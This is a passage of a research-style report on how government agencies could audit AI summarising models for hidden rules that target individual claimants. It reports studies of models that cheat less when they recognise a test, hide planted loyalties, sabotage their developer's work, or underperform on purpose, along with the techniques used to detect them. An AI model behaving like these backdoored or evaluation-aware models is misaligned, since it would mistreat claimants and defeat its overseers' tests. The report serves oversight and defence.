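Colorado's method could expose an omission in a single claim. If the model failed to suggest an important question, an adjudicator working without the model might still ask it, and a reviewer would see the two drafts side by side. But the trial's main result was an average over all the claims. Reviewers rated their preferences from −2 to +2, and a two-point change in all of one claim's ratings would have moved the average by only about 0.01. A random sample of 200 claims from the running example would also have only a 1% chance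 of including an affected person.

### Reviewing 5,000 files

Agencies keep reviewing cases after a trial ends. In US unemployment insurance, for example, federal and state teams review a random sample of eligibility decisions every quarter. Suppose the agency in the running example draws 5,000 of its million files at random, and reviewers compare each summary with the original file.

Each affected file has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, where n is the number of files reviewed and N is the total. Its chance of escaping review is therefore 1 − n/N. If there are k affected files, the chance that they all escape is about (1 − n/N)^k, so the chance of including at least one is:

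1 − (1 − n/N)^k

With n = 5,000, N = 1,000,000 and k = 50, this is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. If reviewers notice only half the faults they see, each affected file's chance of detection falls from 0.5% to 0.25%, and the overall chance falls to about 12%. The table gives the chance of noticing at least one affected file.

| Files reviewed | 50 people affected, every fault noticed | 50 people affected, half of faults noticed | One person affected, every fault noticed | One person affected, half of faults noticed |
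|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 22% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 58,000 | 95% | 77% | 5.8% | 2.9% |
| 950,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 48% |

Reviewers who catch every fault need to check about 58,000 files for a 95% chance of finding an affected one, or 950,000 if the rule targets one person. If they miss half the faults, their chance of finding that one person is at most 50%, even if they check every file.

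Home Office staff without the tool took about 72 minutes per transcript on average, since the 23 minutes it saved was 32% of their time. At that speed, reading 5,000 transcripts would take 6,000 hours. Reading 58,000 would take about 70,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for more than 40 people.

Reviewers could also find an affected file without discovering the rule. If 9% of the agency's summaries have ordinary flaws, as in the Home Office pilot, the 5,000 files contain about 450 flawed summaries and, on average, 0.25 affected files. The chance that they contain two or more affected files is under 3%. A reviewer who found one would have little reason to treat it differently from the 450 or so with ordinary flaws, and even two might have nothing visible in common except their omissions. A model that made fewer ordinary mistakes would help, but a flaw rate of 1% would still leave about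 50 flawed summaries in the sample.

Accuracy scores have the same weakness. The 50 omissions raise the model's overall error rate by 0.005 percentage points. An error rate of 9% measured on 5,000 files has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, 160 times that increase, so removing the rule would make no detectable difference to the score.

An agency can improve its chances of finding an affected person by reviewing only refused claims. Suppose it refuses 400,000 of the million claims, and all 50 affected people are among those refused. A random sample of 5,000 refusals would then have about a 47% chance of including at least one of them, more than double the chance for a sample of the same size drawn from all claims. But it would miss anyone the model had wrongly helped to succeed. Testing the model with every identity in the caseload would avoid the need to sample people.

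### What a caseworker can notice

Having a caseworker review every file can solve the sampling problem only if the caseworker reads more than the summary. If a summary leaves out the police visit to the asylum applicant's brother, it could be identical to an accurate summary of an interview in which she never mentioned the police. Even a careful caseworker who reads only the summary cannot tell which interview it came from.

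Even caseworkers who have the transcript may not check it if they trust the tool too much, which is called automation bias. Magesh and colleagues found little sign of it in Colorado, where reviewers strongly preferred the drafts adjudicators submitted over the model's own drafts (202 comparisons, p < 0.001). This is good evidence that experienced staff can improve a draft, but the Colorado adjudicators had the claim and the employer's reply on the same screen as the draft, and they were not working through a backlog. Their results are weak evidence about how carefully caseworkers check a summary when they are using it to avoid rereading a 50-page transcript.

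Magesh and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software engineers using AI assistance introduced more security vulnerabilities into their code, yet were more confident that it had none. The trial concerned programming, but it is a reason not to rely on caseworkers' own assurances, which were the Home Office's only check for over-reliance.

A more direct test would be to remove a known important fact from some summaries of old cases and count how many caseworkers noticed. Neither agency reported doing this. An agency could use the result to judge whether the assumption that caseworkers notice half of faults is realistic for its own staff or much too optimistic.

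### Test files that never meet the trigger

An agency can test a model more cheaply by inventing cases. Staff might write several hundred imaginary claims, decide what a good summary of each should contain, and run them through the model whenever the supplier changes it. Invented cases protect claimants' privacy and can cover rare situations. They work well for finding faults that depend on general features of a file, such as its length or the order of events.

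Accuracy tests and random case reviews may never include a trigger that depends on a real person. If the trigger is one claimant's name or case number, an invented claimant will match it only by luck. Removing the names from real files also removes any trigger that depends on a name. To test for a voice trigger, the agency would need a recording of the right speaker, and an actor reading the transcript would not be enough.

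Behaviour triggered by a combination of facts is even harder to find. If three unrelated facts each apply to one claimant in 100, all three will apply to about one in a million. A test writer could include each fact in several files without putting all three in the same one.

Using past claims unchanged, as Colorado did inside its secure environment, keeps the names and the combinations. But it covers only people who have already claimed, so it would not trigger a rule aimed at someone who has not yet applied.

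### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if nobody has planted anything in it. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

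A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily decided that it is, or changed its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use when asked. The models were shown 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts from real use, and each was scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's closed models the newest did best.

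The transcripts came mostly from chat and programming, so the scores may not carry over to benefit claims, but some of the clues probably do. For example, the models were asked whether an exchange seemed to have arisen naturally, with spontaneous phrasing and an informal tone. A claim that staff invented to test one legal point may be much tidier than a real one. Test files written by a language model could contain further clues, since Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript affected how test-like it seemed.

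It is less clear how recognising a test changes what a model does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how models acting as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its performance significantly, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction if it was wrong.

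A small experiment on another company's model points to the opposite risk, that a test can make a model look better than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result may also fit with OpenAI's finding, because the added line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that the task was part of a benchmark.

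Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 also found signs that awareness of a test affected the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that investigators examined the model's internal activity and another model scored what they found. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a specific choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can simply adjust a test score for the effect.

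An agency should therefore be cautious about a good result on files that look like a test. This is probably a smaller concern for GPT-4o or Colorado's fine-tuned model, which are much older than Mythos 5.2, but it will grow as agencies replace them with newer models. More realistic tests can help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI laboratory, and the models could not reliably distinguish those scenarios from real use. In casework, the closest equivalent is to run complete past files through the same software and system prompt that caseworkers use, without labelling them as tests.

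## What does changing only the identity on a case file reveal?

In an identity swap, an auditor runs one case file through a model twice, changing only the person's identity. Suppose a model leaves a police visit out of its summary of an asylum interview, but includes it when the same interview appears under another name. The length of the transcript cannot explain the difference, because both versions are equally long. Either the model responded to the name, or its output happened to vary between runs. CrowdStrike applied the same principle when it tested DeepSeek-R1 by varying an irrelevant detail in the prompt.

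The method suits government agencies unusually well because an agency holds the list of people it serves and can try every name on it, while an outside researcher would have to guess which names to try.

### How to run a swap

The auditor first fixes the model version, the system prompt, the settings and everything else except the identity. The settings include the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, and the seed, which determines which random numbers the software uses. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared patients on the same case and the same seed, which removes some of the chance differences. An agency that runs its own model can fix the seed, but a supplier may not let its customers set one.

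The auditor next replaces every identifier consistently. The name may also appear in an email address, a relative's surname or a quoted letter, and the case number may appear on every page. If the swap changes the person's sex, the pronouns and titles have to change too. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a program that makes such changes by fixed rules. It has to select "him" or "his" when replacing "her", and it leaves quotations and phrases such as "White House" unchanged. An auditor looking for a rule about one person can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing a replacement name that suggests the same sex and background.

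After running both versions, the auditor compares the facts in the two summaries rather than the wording, which will almost always differ. The facts that matter to the claim must be listed in advance. The auditor then records which of them each summary contains and whether any recommendation has changed.

Finally, the auditor runs the unchanged file several more times to measure natural variation. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues did this in *Instability Floors* (2026) with a model that made clinical decisions about 16 invented patients. They ran each case ten times, and the decision differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs they compared. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

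Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but may not remove it. It eliminated inconsistent answers in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own machine. A model hosted by an outside company still gave inconsistent answers in 22 of 960 comparisons. An agency should in any case test the model at the settings its caseworkers use, since those are the ones that affect claimants.

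Counting disagreements between the two versions can also hide a real effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a yes-or-no result, the expected rate of disagreement is:

average natural variation of the two versions + δ²

Suppose a model summarises two versions of a case file that differ only in the person's name, and it omits a fact from 10% of summaries under the first name and 20% under the second. Two summaries of the first version will differ on whether they include the fact 18% of the time, and two summaries of the second will differ 32% of the time, for an average of 25%. A summary of one version will differ from a summary of the other 26% of the time. The model omits the fact twice as often under the second name, but the rate of disagreement rises by only one percentage point. The auditor should therefore compare how often the model omits the fact under each name.

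### Social-care summaries in London

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) is the closest published test to government casework. Rickman took descriptions of 617 older people's care needs, written by social workers in a London local authority, and used a language model to produce a male and a female version of each. A program then checked that the two versions had the same number of sentences and that corresponding sentences had the same number of words. Rickman left out records of domestic violence and records that would not make sense with the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

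Four models summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant difference between men and women in sentiment, topics or individual words. Rickman used the 8-billion-parameter model, the same size as the one Colorado adapted, although Colorado's fine-tuning could have changed the model's behaviour.

Google's Gemma did summarise men and women differently. Its summaries of men used about 5% more words related to physical health and 8% more related to mental health. It called men "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times. In one pair of summaries, Gemma wrote that the man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and that the woman had "subsequent health complications". Local authorities allocate care according to need, so a social worker who read only the summaries might think the man needed more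 help.

Rickman also checked whether Gemma was leaving out women's diagnoses or inventing men's. He searched the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented diagnoses, so the differences came mainly from omissions. This is good evidence that a swap can expose omissions, which are the hardest faults to see in a single summary.

But it could not have exposed a rule about the name of one of the 617 people, because the records used pseudonyms instead of real names. The descriptions were also no longer than 500 words, far shorter than a 50-page asylum transcript.

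### Audits of decisions

Audits that change details in case files have produced conflicting results. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. A language model proposed features that might affect the decisions, and a program added each feature to the files or removed it. Most of the effects in hiring were between 3 and 5 percentage points, and they usually favoured women and minority applicants.

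The aim was to find influences that the models did not mention in their written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the file gave them a minority religion rather than a majority one. In one pair of files with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A caseworker who read only one of these explanations would have seen a plausible financial judgement. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed.

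In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found much less. They sent five models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, using 40 pairs of names to signal race and sex. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons in their larger study, and none of those was significant after correction either. Their result is weaker for decisions about opioids than for ratings of pain, because their first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

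The studies used different models, tasks and prompts, so it is hard to say why they disagree. An agency should not assume that a reassuring result for another model applies to its own. In Young and Matthews's study, the same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. None of these audits covered asylum or unemployment claims, and *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) describes bias in language models used for immigration decisions as under-explored.

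Vohra and Ravikiran's findings also suggest that an agency running its own test should submit one realistic file at a time and compare the results afterwards. When the researchers showed the models one application under four names side by side, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models usually recognised a test of fairness or bias. They volunteered that explanation only 2% of the time when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality.

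An agency should also check that its test can find a known fault. Arcuschin and colleagues gave a model 40 secret preferences and found 34 of them. Vohra and Ravikiran added known disparities to their data and recovered the large ones well, but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. The agency can run the same check on a test copy of its model that has a known rule about an invented person.

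All these audits looked for average effects. A rule about one claimant would have affected Vohra and Ravikiran's results only if that claimant's name had been among the few they used. Arcuschin and colleagues' method tests only features that another model proposes, and nothing would lead that model to propose one particular claimant's name.

### Screening a million names

In the running example, the model mistreats 50 of 1,000,000 claimants. To screen them all, the auditors write one test file containing several facts that would decide a claim. They first check which facts a normal summary includes, then run the file under each claimant's name and record whether the extracted facts or the recommendation differ from normal.

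Suppose the result changes 70% of the time for a targeted name and 2% of the time for any other. The auditors run every name three times and flag it if the result changes at least once. The chance of flagging a targeted name is:

1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

For any other name it is:

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

This first round uses 3,000,000 runs and flags about 49 of the 50 targets, along with about 58,800 other people.

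The auditors then run each flagged name ten more times and keep only the names for which the result changes in at least five of those runs. A targeted name passes this test 95.3% of the time, so about 93% of the original targets, or 46 people, remain after both rounds. A name that isn't targeted passes less than once in a million attempts. The expected number of false alarms is 0.04, so there will probably be none.

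The second round adds about 590,000 runs, for a total of roughly 3.6 million. That is more than three and a half years of the model's normal work, at one summary per claimant per year. Using a test file shorter than a typical claim would greatly reduce the computing needed.

These results depend heavily on the assumed rates, as the table shows. Each row uses the same two rounds.

| Change rate for targets | Change rate for others | Changes required in second round | Targets found, out of 50 | Expected false alarms | Total runs |
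|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 5 of 10 | 46 | 0.04 | 3.6 million |
| 70% | 10% | 5 of 10 | 46 | 443 | 5.7 million |
| 35% | 2% | 5 of 10 | 9 | 0.04 | 3.6 million |
| 35% | 2% | 3 of 10 | 27 | 51 | 3.6 million |

More natural variation is fairly easy to handle. In the second row, a third round of ten runs on the remaining names would add only about 4,900 runs and leave fewer than one false alarm on average. A rule that works less often is a bigger problem, because the first round misses more than a quarter of the targets. The 35% figure is realistic, since Krčo and colleagues' planted speech model added or removed a "not" at that rate.

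Auditors can partly control natural variation through their choice of test file. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' study, 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision gave the same result in all ten runs. An auditor can try several files under ordinary names and keep one that produces stable results.

The calculation also assumes that the name alone triggers the rule, and that the file contains something the rule would change. For example, a rule that removes references to police visits has no effect on a file without any. Testing a second kind of claim means running the whole screen again. Each test file should also include the claimant's real case number and date of birth, in case one of those is the trigger.

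A clean result applies only to the model version, system prompt and software that the auditors tested, so the agency has to repeat the test if the supplier replaces the model. An agency that uses a supplier's model would also send a million nearly identical files through the supplier's systems, where an insider could notice the test. People who have not yet applied may not be on the list, though a wider government register would cover more of them. The agency could screen employers in the same way to look for a loyalty to a particular employer.

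### Personal triggers and group bias

A name may change the result because it suggests an ethnic group, a religion or a social class that the model treats differently, so the change does not prove that someone has targeted that person. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a name rarely signals a single attribute.

Group bias could also hide the targets. Suppose 50,000 of the million claimants have names associated with one group, and the result changes 30% of the time for each of them. About 4,900 would pass both rounds. That would reveal a serious problem, but the agency would struggle to pick out the 46 targets it was looking for.

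Testing similar names can show whether the model is responding to one particular name or to something those names have in common. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-department triage, replaces some names with others from the same race and gender, such as "Keisha" with "Aaliyah". For each flagged claimant, an agency could choose 20 names that suggest the same sex, background and generation, and run each ten times. If the result changes in about 140 of those 200 runs, the model is probably responding to something the names share, but if it changes in only about four, the effect is specific to the flagged name.

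Auditors should use more than one comparison name, because any single name may be unusual in some way. Young and Matthews used two names for each group for this reason. The auditors should also try the claimant's first name with other surnames, and the surname with other first names, to find out which part affects the result.

An effect specific to one person can still have an innocent explanation. The claimant may share a name with a celebrity or criminal in the model's training data, or the name may also be an ordinary word. Whatever the cause, the agency now knows whose claim the model may have mishandled and can have someone reread the original file.

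### Running live cases twice

Testing different identities in a standard case file can miss a hidden rule that is triggered only by a particular name combined with particular facts. A model might mistreat a certain claimant only when the claim involves a particular employer. The agency could run each live case twice, once as filed and once with a pseudonym in place of the real identity. If the original file contains the whole trigger, the pseudonym removes the name it depends on.

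This comparison works on a single case because a model, unlike a person, can consider the same file again without remembering it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured bias in individual decisions by comparing a model's answers with and without the person's race and gender. Unlike a screen, live paired runs also let the agency spot the omission before it decides the claim.

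False alarms are harder to rule out, however, because the agency cannot choose stable files. If 2% of pairs differ by chance, testing a million cases would flag about 20,000 false alarms along with 35 of the 50 real targets. Suppose these false alarms come from 40,000 borderline cases in which the model is equally likely to include or omit a fact. Repeating the comparison ten times and requiring at least five of the ten pairs to differ would still leave more than 12,000 false alarms.

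Comparing the omission rates works much better. The auditors could run both versions of each flagged case 20 times and keep only the cases where the model omits the fact at least ten more times under the real name than under the pseudonym. Assuming the model never omits a target's fact under a pseudonym, this would leave about 34 targets and 22 false alarms. It would take about 800,000 runs on top of the extra million the pairing requires. A caseworker could read all 56 remaining files in a couple of weeks.

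This comparison works only if the real name is replaced everywhere. If it remains in even one paragraph of the pseudonymised version, it can trigger the rule in both versions, and the difference disappears. Automatic tools are often not reliable enough. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested several on 1,067 American police reports. Microsoft's Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3% of the reports, OpenAI's Privacy Filter in 66.6%, and the researchers' own tool, bc2, in 2.1%.

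Performance also varies with the type of document. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained model that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, where simpler dictionary-based tools found 97%. A casework agency has an advantage because it already has the claimant's name and can search for it directly, but it still needs to check for misspellings, nicknames and scanned pages.

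### Keeping the identity from the model

If a model can do its job without the person's identity, the agency can remove the identity from every file and restore it to the finished summary afterwards. This practice, called blinding, protects people from a hidden rule triggered by a name even if nobody discovers the rule, but it leaves the rule in the model.

Telling the model to disregard the identity is not an adequate substitute. Christian and Mazor tried this with GPT-4.1 on 65 decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and measured how far race and gender information moved its answers from those it gave without the information. The average gap was 3.85 on a logarithmic scale of how strongly the model leaned towards "yes". Telling it to ignore race and gender increased the gap to 4.64, and asking what it would have answered without knowing them increased it to 9.24. These instructions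 reduced some consistent preferences for particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from those it gave without the information. Only a separate copy of the model that had never received the information could give a blind answer.

California already uses blinding on a large scale, though to guard against bias in human prosecutors rather than in a model. State law requires prosecutors to make an initial charging decision from a report with names, race and skin colour removed. According to Walia and colleagues, prosecutors used the redaction tool bc2 for this in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The tool left in some of the information the law covers in 3.3% of the reports they tested.

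Removing those details still left clues to a person's race. Walia and colleagues measured how often a statistical model could tell which of two people arrested in the same county was not White, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 82% of the time with the full report and 70% with only the legally required redactions. Removing locations and more physical description, as bc2 does, reduced this to 63%.

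### Triggers made from the facts of a case

Blinding and paired runs both fail when the trigger is a combination of facts that fits only one claimant. The pseudonymised file contains the same facts, so the model mistreats the claimant in both versions and the auditor sees no difference.

| Trigger | Screening every name | Live paired runs | Blinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name or case number alone | Can find it | Can find it when the person files | Prevents it |
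| Name combined with facts | Misses it unless the test file contains those facts | Can find it | Prevents it |
| Facts alone | Misses it | Misses it | Does not prevent it |

Such combinations are common in official records. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) points out that a specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date can together identify a child with cancer even after every standard identifier has been removed.

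A model might also work out who the person is. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, removed direct identifiers and asked models to name the speakers. Three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training, without searching the web. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, identified 2.8%.

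Wen and Li also masked the remaining names of places and organisations in 143 of the interviews. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of these, though most of the models they tried could search the web. The figure overstates the general risk because they had chosen interviews in which at least one model had already identified the speaker. But it shows that removing names may do little to hide the identity of someone whose history is easy to recognise.

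Other researchers have identified real people in this way. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to specific published work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, believe they identified nine of 33 scientists from the same collection, although they could not confirm every match. Both studies used models with web search. In Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, models sometimes linked records to real people during ordinary tasks, without being asked to identify anyone.

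A model can identify some people from their writing style alone. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving 125 words of an unpublished draft to Claude Opus 4.7, which correctly named her as the author. It could not identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports the same result with another published writer.

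Most benefit claimants are probably more like Piper's friends. The people in Wen and Li's study had all described themselves publicly on Reddit. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites earlier research that found a low risk of re-identification for well-anonymised Swiss court rulings. But blinding may work worst for some of the people who most need it. An exiled journalist or opposition politician applying for asylum may have a long public record, and a hostile government might want to target them.

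None of these studies tested a hidden rule that depended on recognising someone from the facts. They show that some models can do this when asked, and sometimes without being asked. They do not show that anyone could reliably make a model mistreat a person whom it recognised this way.

An agency can look for fact-based triggers by changing the facts as well as the name. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details with plausible false ones, the models' average success rate fell from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some models identified the contradictions but treated them as transcription errors. In an unemployment claim, an auditor could change the town, the employer's name and the claimant's former job, but not the reason for leaving. If the model then includes a fact it had repeatedly omitted, the auditor can restore the original details one at a time to find out which ones affect the omission.

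Changing only the identity is much harder in asylum cases, where the village, the dates and the applicant's political role may be the basis of the claim. Changing those details could legitimately change what belongs in the summary, so the auditor could not tell whether a difference between summaries was a fault.

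## Can auditors find the rule by questioning the model or reading its training data?

When auditors cannot change the facts of an asylum claim without changing the claim itself, they can instead look for a hidden rule by questioning the model or reading its training data. They can ask the model whether it treats anyone differently, or give it situations in which it might. Researchers have tried both questioning and reading the data on models with deliberately planted rules. Questioning mostly failed unless the auditors already knew a good deal about the rule. Reading the training data worked better, but agencies can rarely do it.

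### Blind auditing games

These experiments follow the design of *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams who did not know what the objective was. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The Home Office has about the same access as the fourth team.

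A game with four teams is too small to show how often such an audit would succeed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that underperform on purpose, but it had only ten models and one team of auditors. Human auditors cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so later researchers have measured detection rates with fixed sets of questions or with AI agents, which can start each attempt with no memory of the last.

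### A loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger planted the same loyalty to one named politician in three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. If a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

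At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it. It appeared in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians, and in at most 2.5% of conversations about the target politician in which the user's views were not extreme. On everyday requests, the models' output was almost the same as before. A model about the size of Colorado's can therefore have a rule that singles out one person and barely changes its other behaviour.

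Lamerton and Roger also made a less selective 7-billion-parameter model, which showed the behaviour in 19% of conversations about other politicians. Their grading model tended to over-report the behaviour, so the true figure may be nearer 13%. Most of the false triggers involved politicians who resembled the intended one. An auditor might find a crude rule like this by asking about similar politicians, but would probably miss a precise one.

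### What the auditors had to know

Lamerton and Roger tested these models at five levels of auditor knowledge. At each level they used five fixed techniques and Petri, an automated auditor that Anthropic released in 2025.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best result for any fixed technique | Result with Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from unmodified models |
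| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| 3 | The above, and the trigger | 0% | No clear difference |
| 4 | Models can have secret loyalties, and which politician this one favours | 17% | No clear difference |
| 5 | Both the trigger and the politician | 33% | Loyalty seen in 40–50% of conversations, but an unmodified model gave similar answers in 70% |

The simplest fixed technique was to ask the model who it was loyal to. In another, the auditor wrote the opening words of the model's answer and let it continue. A third did the same with what looked like the model's private notes. A fourth removed the chat format and gave the model text to complete. In the last, the auditor wrote the first message and the model wrote both sides of the conversation from there. Each technique produced 30 responses per model at each level.

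At the first three levels, none of these techniques revealed the loyalty in any model. When the auditors knew who the politician was, direct questions to the 7-billion-parameter model worked best, but they succeeded in only five of 30 attempts. With so few, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 34%.

Knowing the trigger did not help without the politician's name, probably because the loyalty rarely appeared for anyone else. A casework auditor would be in a similar position if they suspected that a model left police visits out of some summaries but did not know whose summaries were affected.

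A model's admission is also weak evidence. The grading model flagged 106 responses from the fixed techniques as revealing the loyalty, but the researchers confirmed only 71 of them on reading. Models often invent hidden loyalties when asked leading questions, so an agency that asked GPT-4o whether it mistreats a certain claimant could not trust either answer.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They planted five behaviours that appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the model's answers. One model stopped warning users about obvious dangers in that case. The researchers tried ten ways of drawing the behaviours out, by starting the model's answer for it or asking it to play another character. None distinguished the models with a planted behaviour from control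 models without one.

### Comparing the politician with others

Petri uses one model, which follows the auditor's instructions, to hold long conversations with the model under test, and another to score the transcripts. This can reveal behaviour that a single question would miss. But even when Petri was given full information about the loyalty, its results were hard to interpret because the smallest unmodified model gave loyal-looking answers more often than the version with the planted loyalty. The unmodified model gave those answers simply because it was willing to help with harmful requests.

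Lamerton and Roger therefore ran a matched-control test, which works like an identity swap. They repeated the fully informed audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the one it was loyal to. That politician stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the fixed techniques, the loyalty appeared in 18% of 50 responses about that politician and in 4% to 8% of those about each of the others. These numbers are small, but the difference was in the same direction in all four comparisons. The test failed when the auditors knew the politician but not the trigger, because the loyalty then appeared too rarely to measure.

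*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, from a weekend hackathon in July 2026, reports a similar result. A participant questioned a model with a planted loyalty, and it denied having any. When given identical business and legal scenarios about two organisations, the model recommended strict scrutiny for one and made excuses for the other. This was one person's test of one model, so it shows that the comparison can work but not how often.

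Lamerton and Roger suggest running about 20 Petri conversations for each pair of politician and trigger, so testing 200 politicians with 50 triggers would take 200,000 conversations. They consider this brute-force search impractical and recommend starting with the most likely pairs.

### Reading the worst transcripts

Automated auditing has done better when the auditors had a good idea of who the victim might be. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's own work. The models generally behaved normally for other users, although some of the sabotage spread to unrelated programming. A researcher had two hours to distinguish these three models from two harmless ones, using about 2,100 conversations generated by Petri, and classified all five correctly.

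Petri's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and its notes on individual conversations usually flagged it. But the harmless models also misbehaved in minor ways, and the averages hid the few serious examples. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

An agency that tests a summarising model should likewise read the lowest-scoring summaries instead of relying on the average score.

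Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and one model's goal of sabotaging Anthropic appeared in its written reasoning. Their result is therefore good evidence about open misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence about a model that leaves a sentence out of a summary.

### Which tools helped an AI investigator

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest comparison of auditing tools in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

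The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. It easily found behaviours that appeared in almost every reply, such as flattery. Giving it summaries of Petri's conversations lowered the rate to 30.9%, because it tended to follow up Petri's suggestions instead of exploring for itself. Petri's standard instructions also focused on high-stakes sabotage, which had little to do with most of the planted behaviours.

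The best tools used another model to write many varied prompts at once, ran them on the audited model and showed the agent the results. One gave the audited model pieces of text to continue and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had it write messages as if it were the user (53.2%), and a third wrote the start of its answers (51.6%). When the agent had to apply the same techniques itself, they made almost no difference. In two-thirds of the attempts where the agent could ask for text completions, it never did so. Tools that read the models' internal activity helped less overall than the best prompting tools.

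One of the 14 behaviours depended on who the user was. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. In ordinary conversation, the agent rarely discovered this. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it often wrote users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two versions of the model.

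A casework agency could try something similar by having its model write hundreds of imaginary claims and checking whether any name or employer came up unexpectedly often. The strongest version of the technique requires changing the format, which an agency can do with an open-weight model but might not be able to do through a supplier's interface. A rule about one obscure claimant might also leave a fainter trace than one about a well-known company's staff.

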